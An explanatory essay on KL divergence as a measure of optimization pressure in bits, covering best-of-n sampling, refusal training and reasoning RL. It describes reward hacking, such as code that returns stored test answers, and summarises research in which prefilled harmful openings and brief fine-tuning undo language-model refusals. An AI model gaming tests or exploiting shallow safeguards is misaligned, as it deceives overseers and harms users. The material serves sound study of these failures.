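# KL divergence as a budget of optimization pressure measured in bits

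## What it means to measure optimization in bits

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it to statistics in 1951. Developers of language models use it to track how far training has moved a model from its starting point, and often use it during training to limit that movement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model that maximizes only a learned reward may exploit the errors in that reward. Developers hope that a model that stays close to its starting point will find fewer of those errors.

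KL divergence can be measured in bits, which lets us quantify optimization pressure. One bit corresponds to keeping the better-scoring half of a model's responses and discarding the rest, while ten bits correspond to keeping about the best one in a thousand. A cap on KL can then be treated as a budget of optimization pressure. We can ask how much a model's behavior can change within a given budget, and whether a small average KL per response still allows rare, bad behavior.

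### Policies, rewards and exploits

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and a sampler draws a response from that distribution. The distribution is the model's policy. KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed from the reference policy, which is the policy before optimization. The reference policy is often a copy of the model saved after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which the model learns from example answers.

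Suppose a prompt asks for a function that sorts a list of dates, and a program runs the submitted code on three test lists. Under the reference policy, 75% of responses fail at least one test, 24% contain a function that sorts any list correctly, and 1% contain code that doesn't sort but returns stored answers for the three test lists. A proxy reward is the score that someone optimizes in place of the quality they want. Here the proxy reward is passing all three tests, and the wanted quality is a function that works on any list. The stored-answer response is an exploit because it earns the proxy reward without that quality. Its base rate, or probability under the reference policy, is 1%.

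The crudest way to optimize is to sample responses until one passes the tests, then keep that one. Under the resulting policy, 96% of responses are working functions and 4% are exploits. Both are four times as common as before, because both pass the tests.

### The size of the target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed a general measure of optimization in a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires a set of possible outcomes and a preference ordering that ranks them. If a fraction *p* of all the outcomes rank at least as high as the one achieved, the optimization power is log₂(1/*p*) bits. A fraction of one in a million gives about 20 bits, and one in a trillion gives about 40. Yudkowsky used the logarithm because real optimizers hit targets so small that ordinary fractions are inconvenient. For example, it would take far more than a trillion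 random reorderings of a book's letters to match a Shakespeare play.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that compares proposals of this kind, gives a smaller example. Someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight, or one in four, are at least that good. The post also replaces the count of outcomes with a default distribution, which describes what would happen without the optimizer. A score of 2 bits then means that the default probability of doing at least this well was one in four. In the sorting example, the reference policy passes the tests 25% of the time, so a passing response scores 2 bits.

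Readers of both posts raised a few objections that matter for language models. One is that the default distribution is hard to pin down. One commenter pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and that working out the right default for each place is most of the problem. Language-model training mostly avoids this difficulty, because anyone who has the reference policy's file can compute the probability it assigns to a given response. The choice of reference policy still matters, because a distance measured from it doesn't include the bits that went into making it. If the reference policy already exploits its tests often, exploiting them more takes few additional bits.

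Another objection is that the measure leaves out effort. Bits describe how unusual the result is, regardless of how many trials or how much computation the optimizer used. In blind sampling, bits do track effort, since hitting a one-in-2^k target takes about 2^k draws on average. But gradient training adjusts the model's weights directly and doesn't follow this rule.

The measure also doesn't reflect the size of an improvement, because it uses only ranks. *Optimisation Measures*, the sequel to the 2023 post, gives an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome is worth 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives the best or the worst outcome on a coin flip has an expected value of only 2, yet it scores 0.79 bits on average. The sequel lists requirements for a measure that would reflect the sizes of utilities, and proves that any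 measure meeting the six formal ones is just expected utility on a different scale. A given number of bits therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in reward. Two bits of selection may raise the score slightly or enormously, depending on how scores are spread under the reference policy.

### KL and the price of a filter

KL gets to bits by a different route. Write π(y) for the probability that the optimized policy assigns to a response y, and ρ(y) for the probability that the reference policy assigns to it. Then

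KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ρ(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. In words: draw responses from the optimized policy, note for each the log of how much more likely the optimized policy makes it than the reference policy does, and take the average. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. Each prompt has its own KL, so researchers report an average over a collection of prompts, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain.

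Applying this definition to a filter connects KL divergence to selection. Suppose a filter keeps only the responses in an event E, such as "the code passes the tests", that has probability p under the reference policy. This sets the probability of every other response to zero and divides the probability of each remaining response by p, so that the probabilities again sum to one. Each remaining response then has a log ratio of log(1/p), so the average is log(1/p) too. In the sorting example, p is one quarter and the KL is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's count. In general, a filter that keeps one response in 2^k gives a KL divergence of k bits.

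The filtered policy has the smallest KL from the reference policy of any policy that makes E certain. If a policy produces only responses in E, its KL from the reference policy equals log(1/p) plus its KL from the filtered policy, and KL cannot be negative. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, is similar to the filter but makes high-reward responses more likely without guaranteeing them. Its KL from the reference policy is somewhat less than log n.

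Papers on language models mostly use natural logarithms, for which the unit is the nat. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| KL in nats | KL in bits | Equivalent filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 1 | 1 response in 2 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 1 in 2.7 |
| 4.6 | 6.6 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 1 in 22,026 |
| 20 | 28.9 | 1 in about 485 million |

Even 10 nats is enough to turn a response that the reference policy gives once in 22,026 tries into the only response the optimized policy gives. In the sorting example, 4.6 nats would be enough to make the exploit certain.

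### Where the two measures part

The filter is a special case in which KL and Yudkowsky's measure agree. In other cases they can differ a lot, because KL doesn't depend on a preference ordering. Suppose half of the reference policy's functions have explanatory comments, regardless of whether they pass. If training makes the model pass every test and also comment every function, the KL is 3 bits. Two of those bits come from passing the tests, and the third comes from adding comments, which the tests don't check.

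*Optimisation Measures* describes a proposal by the researcher Scott Garrabrant that separates optimization from incidental change. The proposal treats KL as a measure of disturbance, whatever the goal, and credits an optimizer only with the smallest disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good. It counts any further disturbance as wasted. By this standard, the KL measured in a training run is an upper bound on optimization for the proxy reward, because it also includes any accompanying drift in tone, length or layout. A large KL is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to exploit anything.

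The other difference is that KL compares two policies, while Yudkowsky's measure applies to a single outcome. The reference policy will occasionally produce a one-in-a-thousand response by luck. That response scores about 10 bits on Yudkowsky's scale, but the KL is zero because nobody changed the policy. Averaging his scores over responses does not remove this difference. In the sorting example, the reference policy passes a quarter of the time and scores 2 bits when it does, so it averages half a bit without any optimization.

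### KL as evidence

Yudkowsky described his number as how surprised an observer would be by an outcome if no optimizer were at work, and he took a high number to be strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats a fallacy familiar from p-values. The evidence depends on how probable the actual outcome is under one hypothesis compared with the other, whereas Yudkowsky's number is based on the probability of an outcome at least as good. If every optimizer under consideration would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though only one in 1,024 unoptimized outcomes would be at least as good.

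KL passes this test because it is built from the ratio the commenter asked for. If a response is twice as likely under the optimized policy as under the reference policy, seeing it gives one bit of evidence that the optimized policy produced it. KL is the average of that evidence over responses the optimized policy produces. *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* includes this interpretation. An observer who starts at even odds and sees one response from the filtered sorting policy moves to odds of four to one that the filtered policy produced it. Evidence from independent responses adds up, so a policy with a KL of 0.1 bits per response yields about 10 bits over a hundred responses, which moves even odds to roughly a thousand to one.

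KL therefore describes how easily two policies can be told apart, as well as how much selection separates them. If the KL between two policies is very small, no test on a single response can reliably distinguish them. This guarantee weakens over the many responses a deployed model writes, because a test can combine evidence from all of them.

### Direction and zeros

KL is not symmetric, so its value depends on which policy's responses are averaged over. The form above averages over the optimized policy's responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models with human judgments, calls this the reverse KL to the reference policy and explains that the penalty is large where the optimized policy puts substantial probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. Averaging over the reference policy's responses instead would penalize the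 optimized policy for giving low probability to responses that the reference policy often produces, which is closer to what developers want when they train one model to copy another.

If the optimized policy does something 10% of the time and the reference policy does it 1% of the time, the KL is 0.14 nats in the usual direction and 0.07 nats in the opposite direction. For the sorting filter, the KL is 2 bits in the usual direction but infinite in the opposite direction, because the reference policy sometimes writes failing code and the filtered policy never does. Garrabrant's formula uses the opposite direction, so his figures do not carry over directly to training runs. In the usual direction, dropping old behavior adds little KL; if a model gives up half of everything it used to write, that adds one bit.

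If the reference policy gives a response a probability of exactly zero and the optimized policy gives it any positive probability, the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite, and so is the KL divergence. A finite KL budget therefore rules out any response that the reference policy could never produce. This is weaker protection than it seems, because a language model's output layer normally gives every token (the word or word fragment the model writes at each step) some positive probability. Almost any text is possible under the reference policy, and the number of bits needed to make it likely depends on its base rate.

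### From tokens to whole responses

A model writes one token at a time, with a separate distribution over the next token at each position. The probability of a whole response is the product of these next-token probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the log ratio for a response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Averaging over responses from the optimized policy gives the chain rule: total KL, over whole responses or conversations, equals the expected sum of the per-token KLs.

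A small per-token KL can therefore add up to a large total. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 10 nats over a 1,000-token response and 100 nats over 10,000 tokens. Two models with the same total and per-token average can also differ in where they depart from the reference policy. Over 1,000 tokens, one model could reach 10 nats by shifting its style slightly at every position. Another could match the reference policy at 999 positions and, at the remaining one, always choose a token that the reference policy would have chosen once in 22,026 times. The concentrated change is more troubling for anyone worried about exploits, because one decision early in a response can determine what the rest of it does.

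Nobody can compute total KL exactly for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible string. Developers estimate it by sampling responses and averaging their log ratios. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and Amini and colleagues point out that it can even come out negative, although true KL is never negative. They use the chain rule to reduce the noise, computing the full KL between the two next-token distributions at each position of a sampled response instead of only the log ratio of the sampled token. This cut the noise substantially when they trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write positive movie reviews. Because of this noise, a single KL figure reported from a training run deserves some caution, particularly if it rests on few samples.

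Developers can use KL to restrain training as either a budget or a penalty. A KL budget caps total KL and lets the policy pursue proxy reward freely within that cap. A KL penalty sets no cap. It subtracts KL times a coefficient, beta, from the reward, so the policy benefits from increasing KL as long as each additional nat adds more than beta to the proxy reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that token-level implementations penalize each token by beta times the difference in log probability, while the reward model usually scores the response only once, at the end.

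## Best-of-n sampling: how strongly a few nats can select

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize a language model's output, because it only selects among the reference policy's responses and leaves the model unchanged. Developers use it to improve answers at inference time and to produce examples for further training. It is a good first case because its KL from the reference policy has a simple formula that depends only on n.

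### Deriving the formula

We assume that scores are continuous, so no two responses tie. Each response has a rank u, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score below it. A response with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of them. The rank of a single draw from the reference policy is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1.

The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's rank is the derivative of that, n·uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. KL is the average log of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns:

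KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u].

Integration by parts gives −1/n for the average of log u over winners, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same integral by comparing one exponential random variable with the largest of n such variables. The result doesn't depend on the reward model because the calculation uses only the samples' ranks.

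| n | KL in nats | KL in bits | Wins against one reference response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 66.7% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.6 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.6 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.5 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 99.998% |

The last column, n/(n + 1), is the probability that best-of-n beats one fresh response from the reference policy. There are n + 1 draws in all, each equally likely to be the best, and best-of-n has n of them. At n = 16, which uses under 2 nats, best-of-n wins 16 times out of 17.

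The formula gives a KL divergence about one nat below log n, which is the divergence for a filter that keeps only the top 1/n of responses. Such a filter draws until a response clears the threshold, which takes n draws on average. Best-of-n stops after n draws even if none cleared it. For large n, this happens about 37% of the time, and best-of-n then returns a response below the threshold. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n at the very top of the ranking and by about n/e at the edge of the top 1/n. A typical winner is about 1/n from the top, where the log of this factor is about log n − 1.

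For n = 1,000, best-of-n has the same KL as a filter that keeps the best 1 in 368 responses. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) conclude that best-of-n has the better win rate for a given KL, while the filter gets more reward from a given amount of sampling. With about 1,000 draws each, the filter loses to a fresh reference response once in 2,000 comparisons and best-of-n once in 1,001.

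### An upper bound on the true KL

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although papers on language models had for several years treated it as exact for any model and any reward. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ, so its KL approaches but never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. Once best-of-n almost always returns the better response, more draws barely change the distribution. At n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.91 nats.

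Pass-or-fail rewards have the same effect. In the sorting example, a quarter of the reference policy's responses pass the tests. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, its KL cannot exceed log 4, or 1.39 nats, however many responses it draws. At n = 16 the true KL is 1.32 nats, compared with 1.84 from the formula. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound on the KL when every response has a different score, and Mroueh extended the result to rewards that give many responses the same score.

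The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include the same response twice. If no response has a probability above δ under the reference policy, and every response has a different score, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 1,000 and no response more likely than one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats. Long, varied responses can easily meet this condition.

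The formula log n − (n − 1)/n can overstate the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling when a single response has high probability, as short factual answers often do. If the highest-scoring response has probability ε, the true KL levels off at log(1/ε), and the formula's error grows roughly as log(nε) once n is much larger than 1/ε. Beirami and colleagues tested prompts on Gemma 9B IT, a small Google model, and found that the formula was already a loose upper bound at n of about 20 for questions such as "What is the capital of France?" They propose an estimate that also uses the returned response's probability under the reference policy, and it followed the true KL closely in their tests.

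This error makes best-of-n look worse than it is. A plot of reward against KL that uses the formula places best-of-n too far to the right, because the actual KL is smaller than the formula gives. More recent theoretical papers, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), use the formula as an inequality.

### How much reward the nats can buy

How far the reward rises for a given KL depends especially on how quickly very high rewards become rare under the reference policy. A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The formal condition is that, for every number λ, the average of exp(λ(r − mean)) under the reference policy is at most exp(λ²σ²/2). In a later version of Mroueh's paper, Mroueh and Nitsure show that under this condition

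reward gain ≤ σ · √(2 · KL),

where the gain is the optimized policy's average reward minus the reference policy's.

The proof is short. For any policy and any positive λ, a standard inequality named after Donsker and Varadhan gives

λ · gain ≤ KL + log E[exp(λ(r − mean))],

with the average on the right taken under the reference policy. The sub-Gaussian condition limits the last term to λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ leaves gain ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2, and the right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2·KL). The argument doesn't mention how anyone produced the policy, so it covers reinforcement learning as well as best-of-n.

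For normally distributed rewards, the expected maximum of 1,000 draws is 3.24σ above the mean, and the bound at 5.91 nats is 3.44σ. An older bound, √(2 log n), which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites as a classical fact about normal variables, gives 3.72σ. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 adds about 4 nats and raises the expected maximum by only about one σ, to roughly 4.3σ.

The bound on the gain in average reward grows with the square root of the KL, so it rises fastest over the first fraction of a nat. It allows a gain of up to 0.14σ at 0.01 nats, 1.41σ at one nat, and 4.47σ at 10 nats. Doubling the largest possible gain takes four times the KL. The bound assumes that rewards have thin tails, and it can fail badly when they are heavy-tailed.

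For most reward distributions, even the best policy falls short of the square-root bound. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived the exact maximum reward gain for a given KL in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. The policy that reaches it maximizes expected reward minus beta times its KL divergence from the reference policy. Its gain equals beta times the sum of the two KL divergences between it and the reference policy, one in each direction. When rewards are normally distributed, this maximum equals the square-root bound, so best-of-1,000 achieves 94% of the largest gain possible at the same KL.

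Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared methods on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving safe replies. Best-of-n, with n up to 10,000, stayed close to the maximum reward at every KL. PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning algorithms that adjust the model's weights, gained much less reward for the same KL, even after an extensive search for good training settings. Part of the KL in those runs was wasted disturbance, in Garrabrant's terms.

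### What selection does to an exploit

Best-of-n selects for high proxy reward, so it also selects for exploits that score well, but it makes no response more than n times as likely as before. It can return only a response that it drew, and if a response has base rate p, the chance that it appears among n draws is at most n·p. The same limit applies to a whole class of responses, such as all programs that return stored test answers.

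An exploit that always scores highest comes close to this limit when it is rare. If each draw contains the exploit with probability p, best-of-n returns it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that at least one of the n draws contains it.

| Base rate of the exploit | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 | n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 47% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 63% | over 99.9% |
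| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.0064% | 0.1% | 5.8% |

Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 uses under 6 nats of KL divergence and turns a response that the reference policy gives once in a thousand tries into the usual answer. An exploit with a base rate of one in a million becomes almost a thousand times as common but is still rare.

An exploit that ties with good responses does far less damage than one that outscores them. In the sorting example, the stored-answer exploit ties with working functions, so its share never exceeds 4%. If the scorer also gave a bonus for speed, and stored answers ran fastest, the exploit would rank first and its share would reach 47% at n = 64.

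More selection can also remove an exploit. Suppose an exploit has a base rate of 1 in 1,000, while genuinely good responses make up 1% of the reference policy's output and all score higher than the exploit. Best-of-n then returns the exploit most often at n of about 95, when it makes up 3.5% of selected responses. At larger n, the draws more often include a good response, and the exploit's share falls toward zero.

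Developers can easily miss a top-ranked exploit when they check a reward model on ordinary responses. If the reward model is wrong by a full point on a 0-to-1 scale, but only on 1 response in 1,000, its average squared error is 0.001. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this average error in its analysis and proves that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a threshold. In one of its experiments on grade-school math problems, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased.

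A rise in KL sometimes indicates that best-of-n has found a rare top-scoring response. Beirami and colleagues computed an example with five possible responses, in which the best one has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. The true KL stays near 1.4 nats while best-of-n mostly returns the best of the four common responses. It starts climbing toward 9.2 nats as n approaches 10,000 and best-of-n selects the rare response more often. The formula log n − (n − 1)/n rises smoothly throughout, so it doesn't reveal this change.

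### Why the n-fold cap comes from sampling

If no response becomes more than n times as likely, then no log ratio exceeds log n, and neither does their average, which is the KL divergence. However, a limit on KL doesn't cap the ratio. A policy with the same 5.91 nats as best-of-1,000 can make one rare response far more than 1,000 times as likely, as long as it still produces that response rarely enough to keep the average down.

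The Rényi divergences are a family that includes KL at order 1, and higher orders give more weight to large ratios. As the order goes to infinity, the divergence becomes the log of the largest ratio, so it bounds every ratio, which KL does not. Mroueh's bound for best-of-n covers the whole family and tends to log n as the order goes to infinity. This log n bound comes from drawing n samples and can't be inferred from a policy's KL alone.

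Selecting in stages can make a response far more likely than ordinary best-of-n can at about the same KL. Beirami and colleagues extend their KL bound to a blockwise version of best-of-n, which picks the best of n continuations for each block of a response. With 10 blocks and two continuations per block, the chain rule limits the total KL to 10 × 0.19, or 1.9 nats. But each choice can nearly double the probability of a block, so a response made up of the highest-scoring blocks can become almost 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. Ordinary best-of-n with about the same KL draws 18 responses and can make no response more than 18 times as likely.

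The cap can also be lower than n. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) studies soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n draws at random, favoring those with higher rewards. If rewards r are scaled from 0 to 1 and selection weights are proportional to exp(s·r), the KL is at most log(n / (1 + (n − 1)e⁻ˢ)). The expression inside the logarithm limits how many times more likely any response can become. With n = 1,000 and s = 3, no response becomes more than 20 times as likely. The paper reports that soft best-of-n reduced overoptimization in experiments, especially with a poor proxy reward, but the method also passes up some of the best draws.

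Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that we cannot rank methods by their vulnerability to exploits using only their distance from the reference policy. A fixed n limits the KL, but whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on both n and the exploit's base rate.

Training on the selected responses weakens the limit that sampling imposes. Meta, for example, fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n outputs. Suppose a model learns to imitate best-of-64 perfectly, and its developer then applies best-of-64 to the new model. The result is the best of 4,096 draws from the original reference policy, because each of the 64 new responses is already equivalent to the best of 64. The KL from that policy is 7.3 nats, and a response can become up to 4,096 times more likely, although each round drew only 64 responses per prompt. Reinforcement learning that adjusts the weights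 directly has no fixed n, so the number of draws doesn't limit how much more likely it can make an exploit.

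## Refusal and reasoning training: how many nats a change of behavior needs

Fine-tuning has no fixed n to limit how far it can move a policy, but any visible change in behavior still needs a minimum amount of KL. Take a behavior that each response either shows or doesn't show, such as refusing a request or reaching the right answer. If the reference policy shows it at rate p and the optimized policy shows it at rate q, the KL is at least

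d(q, p) = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the KL between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. When q is 1, it reduces to log(1/p), the KL of a filter.

### The cheapest way to change a rate

To see why no policy can do it for less, sort all possible responses into those that show the behavior ("yes") and those that don't ("no"). The chain rule that splits KL across tokens also works here, with the class first and the particular response second:

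KL(π ‖ ρ) = d(q, p) + q · KL(within "yes") + (1 − q) · KL(within "no").

The last two terms compare how the two policies spread probability among responses of the same class. Neither can be negative, so the total is at least d(q, p). The same bound follows from reading KL as evidence about which policy produced the responses, since knowing only whether each response was a refusal cannot provide more evidence than reading it.

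A policy reaches the minimum if it multiplies the probability of every "yes" response by q/p and that of every "no" response by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The best policy under a KL penalty has this form when the reward is pass-or-fail. Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training that the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/beta) and then rescales. If a refusal earns 1 and anything else earns 0, every refusal gets the same factor. With a beta of 0.1, a refusal rate of 1% becomes 99.6%. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) also derives the two-coin formula as the exact KL between policies in the family it studies.

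| Behavior | Change in rate | Minimum KL in nats | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmful request | 1% to 50% | 1.61 | 2.3 |
| | 1% to 99% | 4.50 | 6.5 |
| | 1% to 100% | 4.61 | 6.6 |
| Solving a math problem | 25% to 50% | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| | 25% to 90% | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| | 25% to 100% | 1.39 | 2.0 |

A KL divergence of 4.5 nats per prompt is therefore enough to turn a model that complies with almost every harmful request into one that refuses almost all of them. Raising correct answers from 25% to 90% takes 0.95 nats per problem, less than the KL of best-of-16. The same formula applies to rare exploits, for which q stays small.

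These figures are lower bounds, and real training usually goes well above them because it also changes style and length. For example, making every refusal open with a phrase that the reference policy uses in one refusal out of 20 adds about 3 nats through the "within yes" term without changing the refusal rate.

The KL averaged over prompts is never less than the formula gives for the average rates, but it can be much more. For example, a model that scores 25% might solve each problem a quarter of the time, or it might solve a quarter of the problems every time and the rest once in a thousand tries. In the second case, reaching 90% takes an average of at least 4.2 nats per problem, because most of the gain has to come from answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

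### Refusals and the first few tokens

Within each response, the lowest-KL policy adds KL only where the choice of token affects whether the response will be a refusal. One example is a filter that keeps only refusals. At each position, s is the reference policy's chance of ending up with a refusal, given the text so far. The filtered policy multiplies the probability of each possible next token by s after that token, divided by s before it. Where the choice of token makes no difference to the outcome, this ratio is 1, so the distribution doesn't change and no KL is added.

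The first few words of a response usually determine whether a model refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, using two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They gave the base models, which had no safety training, 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. When the researchers began each response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models could already continue a refusal once it was started for them. The safety-trained versions started refusals themselves. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the trained Gemma model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

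The researchers then measured per-token KL between each safety-trained model and its base model along harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. KL was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. The safety-trained models almost never write such answers themselves, so adding up these per-token values doesn't give their total KL. But the low KL at later tokens shows that, once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer was enough to make Llama-2-7B-Chat produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and supplying 40 tokens raised this to 57.0%.

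Qi and colleagues explain that safety training stays this shallow because the reward depends on responses the model writes. A model that always opens with a refusal is hardly ever penalized for what it would have written after a harmful opening. A KL penalty isn't the cause, because total KL also averages over responses that the optimized policy writes. A change that takes effect only after a harmful opening therefore counts in proportion to how often the policy writes that opening. If it does so once in a hundred responses, 5 extra nats of divergence after the opening add only 0.05 nats to the total.

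Developers can train for those cases. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, along with ordinary examples to preserve its usefulness. This raised KL at later positions, and the success rate of the five-token attack fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gets a similar effect by training in stages on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Averaged over three models, its measure of how strongly the model suppresses unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 at positions 20 to 100.

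An attacker who can fine-tune the model can also quickly undo the refusal opening. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. By the two-class formula, that takes at least 3.3 nats per prompt, and most of the KL was again in the first few tokens. Penalizing changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than later changes kept the harmful-answer rate at 4.6% after full fine-tuning on the same kind of data, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. Limiting KL at the positions that decide the outcome therefore worked here, but it requires knowing which positions those are. Once a refusal has begun, continuing it adds little KL, and this matters more in long conversations, where one early change can affect many later turns.

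### Which tokens reasoning training changes

In recent comparisons, reasoning training changed a minority of the tokens in a response, even though a math solution has no single deciding phrase like "I cannot". The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward if it is correct.

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way. The trained models wrote solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the paper compared next-token distributions at each position of those solutions. After training with SimpleRL, which restrains updates fairly tightly, the distributions were almost identical to the base model's at more than 98% of positions. After DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger updates, they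 were almost identical at more than 83%. On average, the differences were largest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

The researchers measured these differences with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds 0.69 nats. Their percentages therefore describe how many positions changed and can't be converted into a total KL.

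To test whether the changed positions matter, Meng and colleagues had the base model write solutions but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two diverged beyond a threshold. The base model alone solved 8.2% of the 2024 problems. Substituting an average of 38 tokens per response, or 3.9%, raised accuracy above 25%, about the level of the SimpleRL model. Matching the DAPO model's 44% took 280 tokens, or 7.8%. Conversely, putting about 29 base-model tokens into each SimpleRL response returned accuracy to the base level. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gain came from many small changes spread over the response.

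At positions with a large divergence, the DAPO model's most probable token was usually one that was already likely under the base model. It was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, and the base model gave it a probability below 1% in only about 5% of cases.

Other results are broadly similar, although the share of tokens depends on how researchers select them. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) recovered the trained models' accuracy by replacing between 5% and 30% of base-model tokens, and needed about 10% with its best selection rule. That rule replaces a token when the trained model gives it a much lower probability than the base model does. The paper attributes the sparsity to the gradient on a sampled token, which is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so tokens the model was already sure of produce almost no update.

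The base model's uncertainty is a good predictor of where the changes will be. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used it to predict which 10% of positions would have the highest KL, with an AUROC of up to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Uncertainty doesn't determine which token to choose at those positions, and the paper argues that reinforcement learning supplies those choices. Meng and colleagues found that DAPO also overturned some predictions the base model had been confident about.

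As with refusals, the opening of a response has a large influence. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) measured KL at each position and found it highest near the start, with a sharp fall afterward, whether the text came from the trained model or the base model. Making base models begin with a selected cue raised their accuracy on a standard set of math problems before any training. For Qwen3-14B, reinforcement learning then added little. A better opening provided much of the gain that training had produced in its first 300 steps.

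All this fits with a low minimum KL divergence, because the reference policy often solves the problem already. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that the problems a trained model can solve are nearly a subset of those its base model can solve. With hundreds of attempts per problem, the base model solved more problems than the trained model. Training had mainly made correct answers more reliable, which is the kind of change that takes few nats in the table above.

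Training produces a much larger KL than the minimum needed for the change in behavior. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B on math with reinforcement learning and raised its accuracy on math tests from 60.4% to 87.8%. This requires at least 0.18 nats per problem. They report a KL of 0.084 from the base model, which must be an average per token to be consistent with that minimum. At that rate, a 500-token solution accumulates 42 nats, more than 200 times the minimum. Some of the excess may be incidental drift, and some may be unavoidable because reaching the minimum would require computing, at every token, how each possible continuation affects the chance of a correct answer, which a network can only approximate.

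### RL's Razor

Supervised fine-tuning moved the same model further. Huan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B to imitate correct solutions from a larger model. The version trained on solutions without extended reasoning reached only 77.2% accuracy, with a per-token KL of 0.372. On one example problem, 15 tokens in the reinforcement-trained model's response had a different rank under the base model, versus 390 for a model trained by imitation.

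In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose a general principle behind such results: among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close in KL to the original. They attribute this to learning on-policy, from responses sampled from the current model. Training can then only make the model's existing responses more or less likely. Imitation instead pulls the model toward the examples it is given, even if it would rarely have written them.

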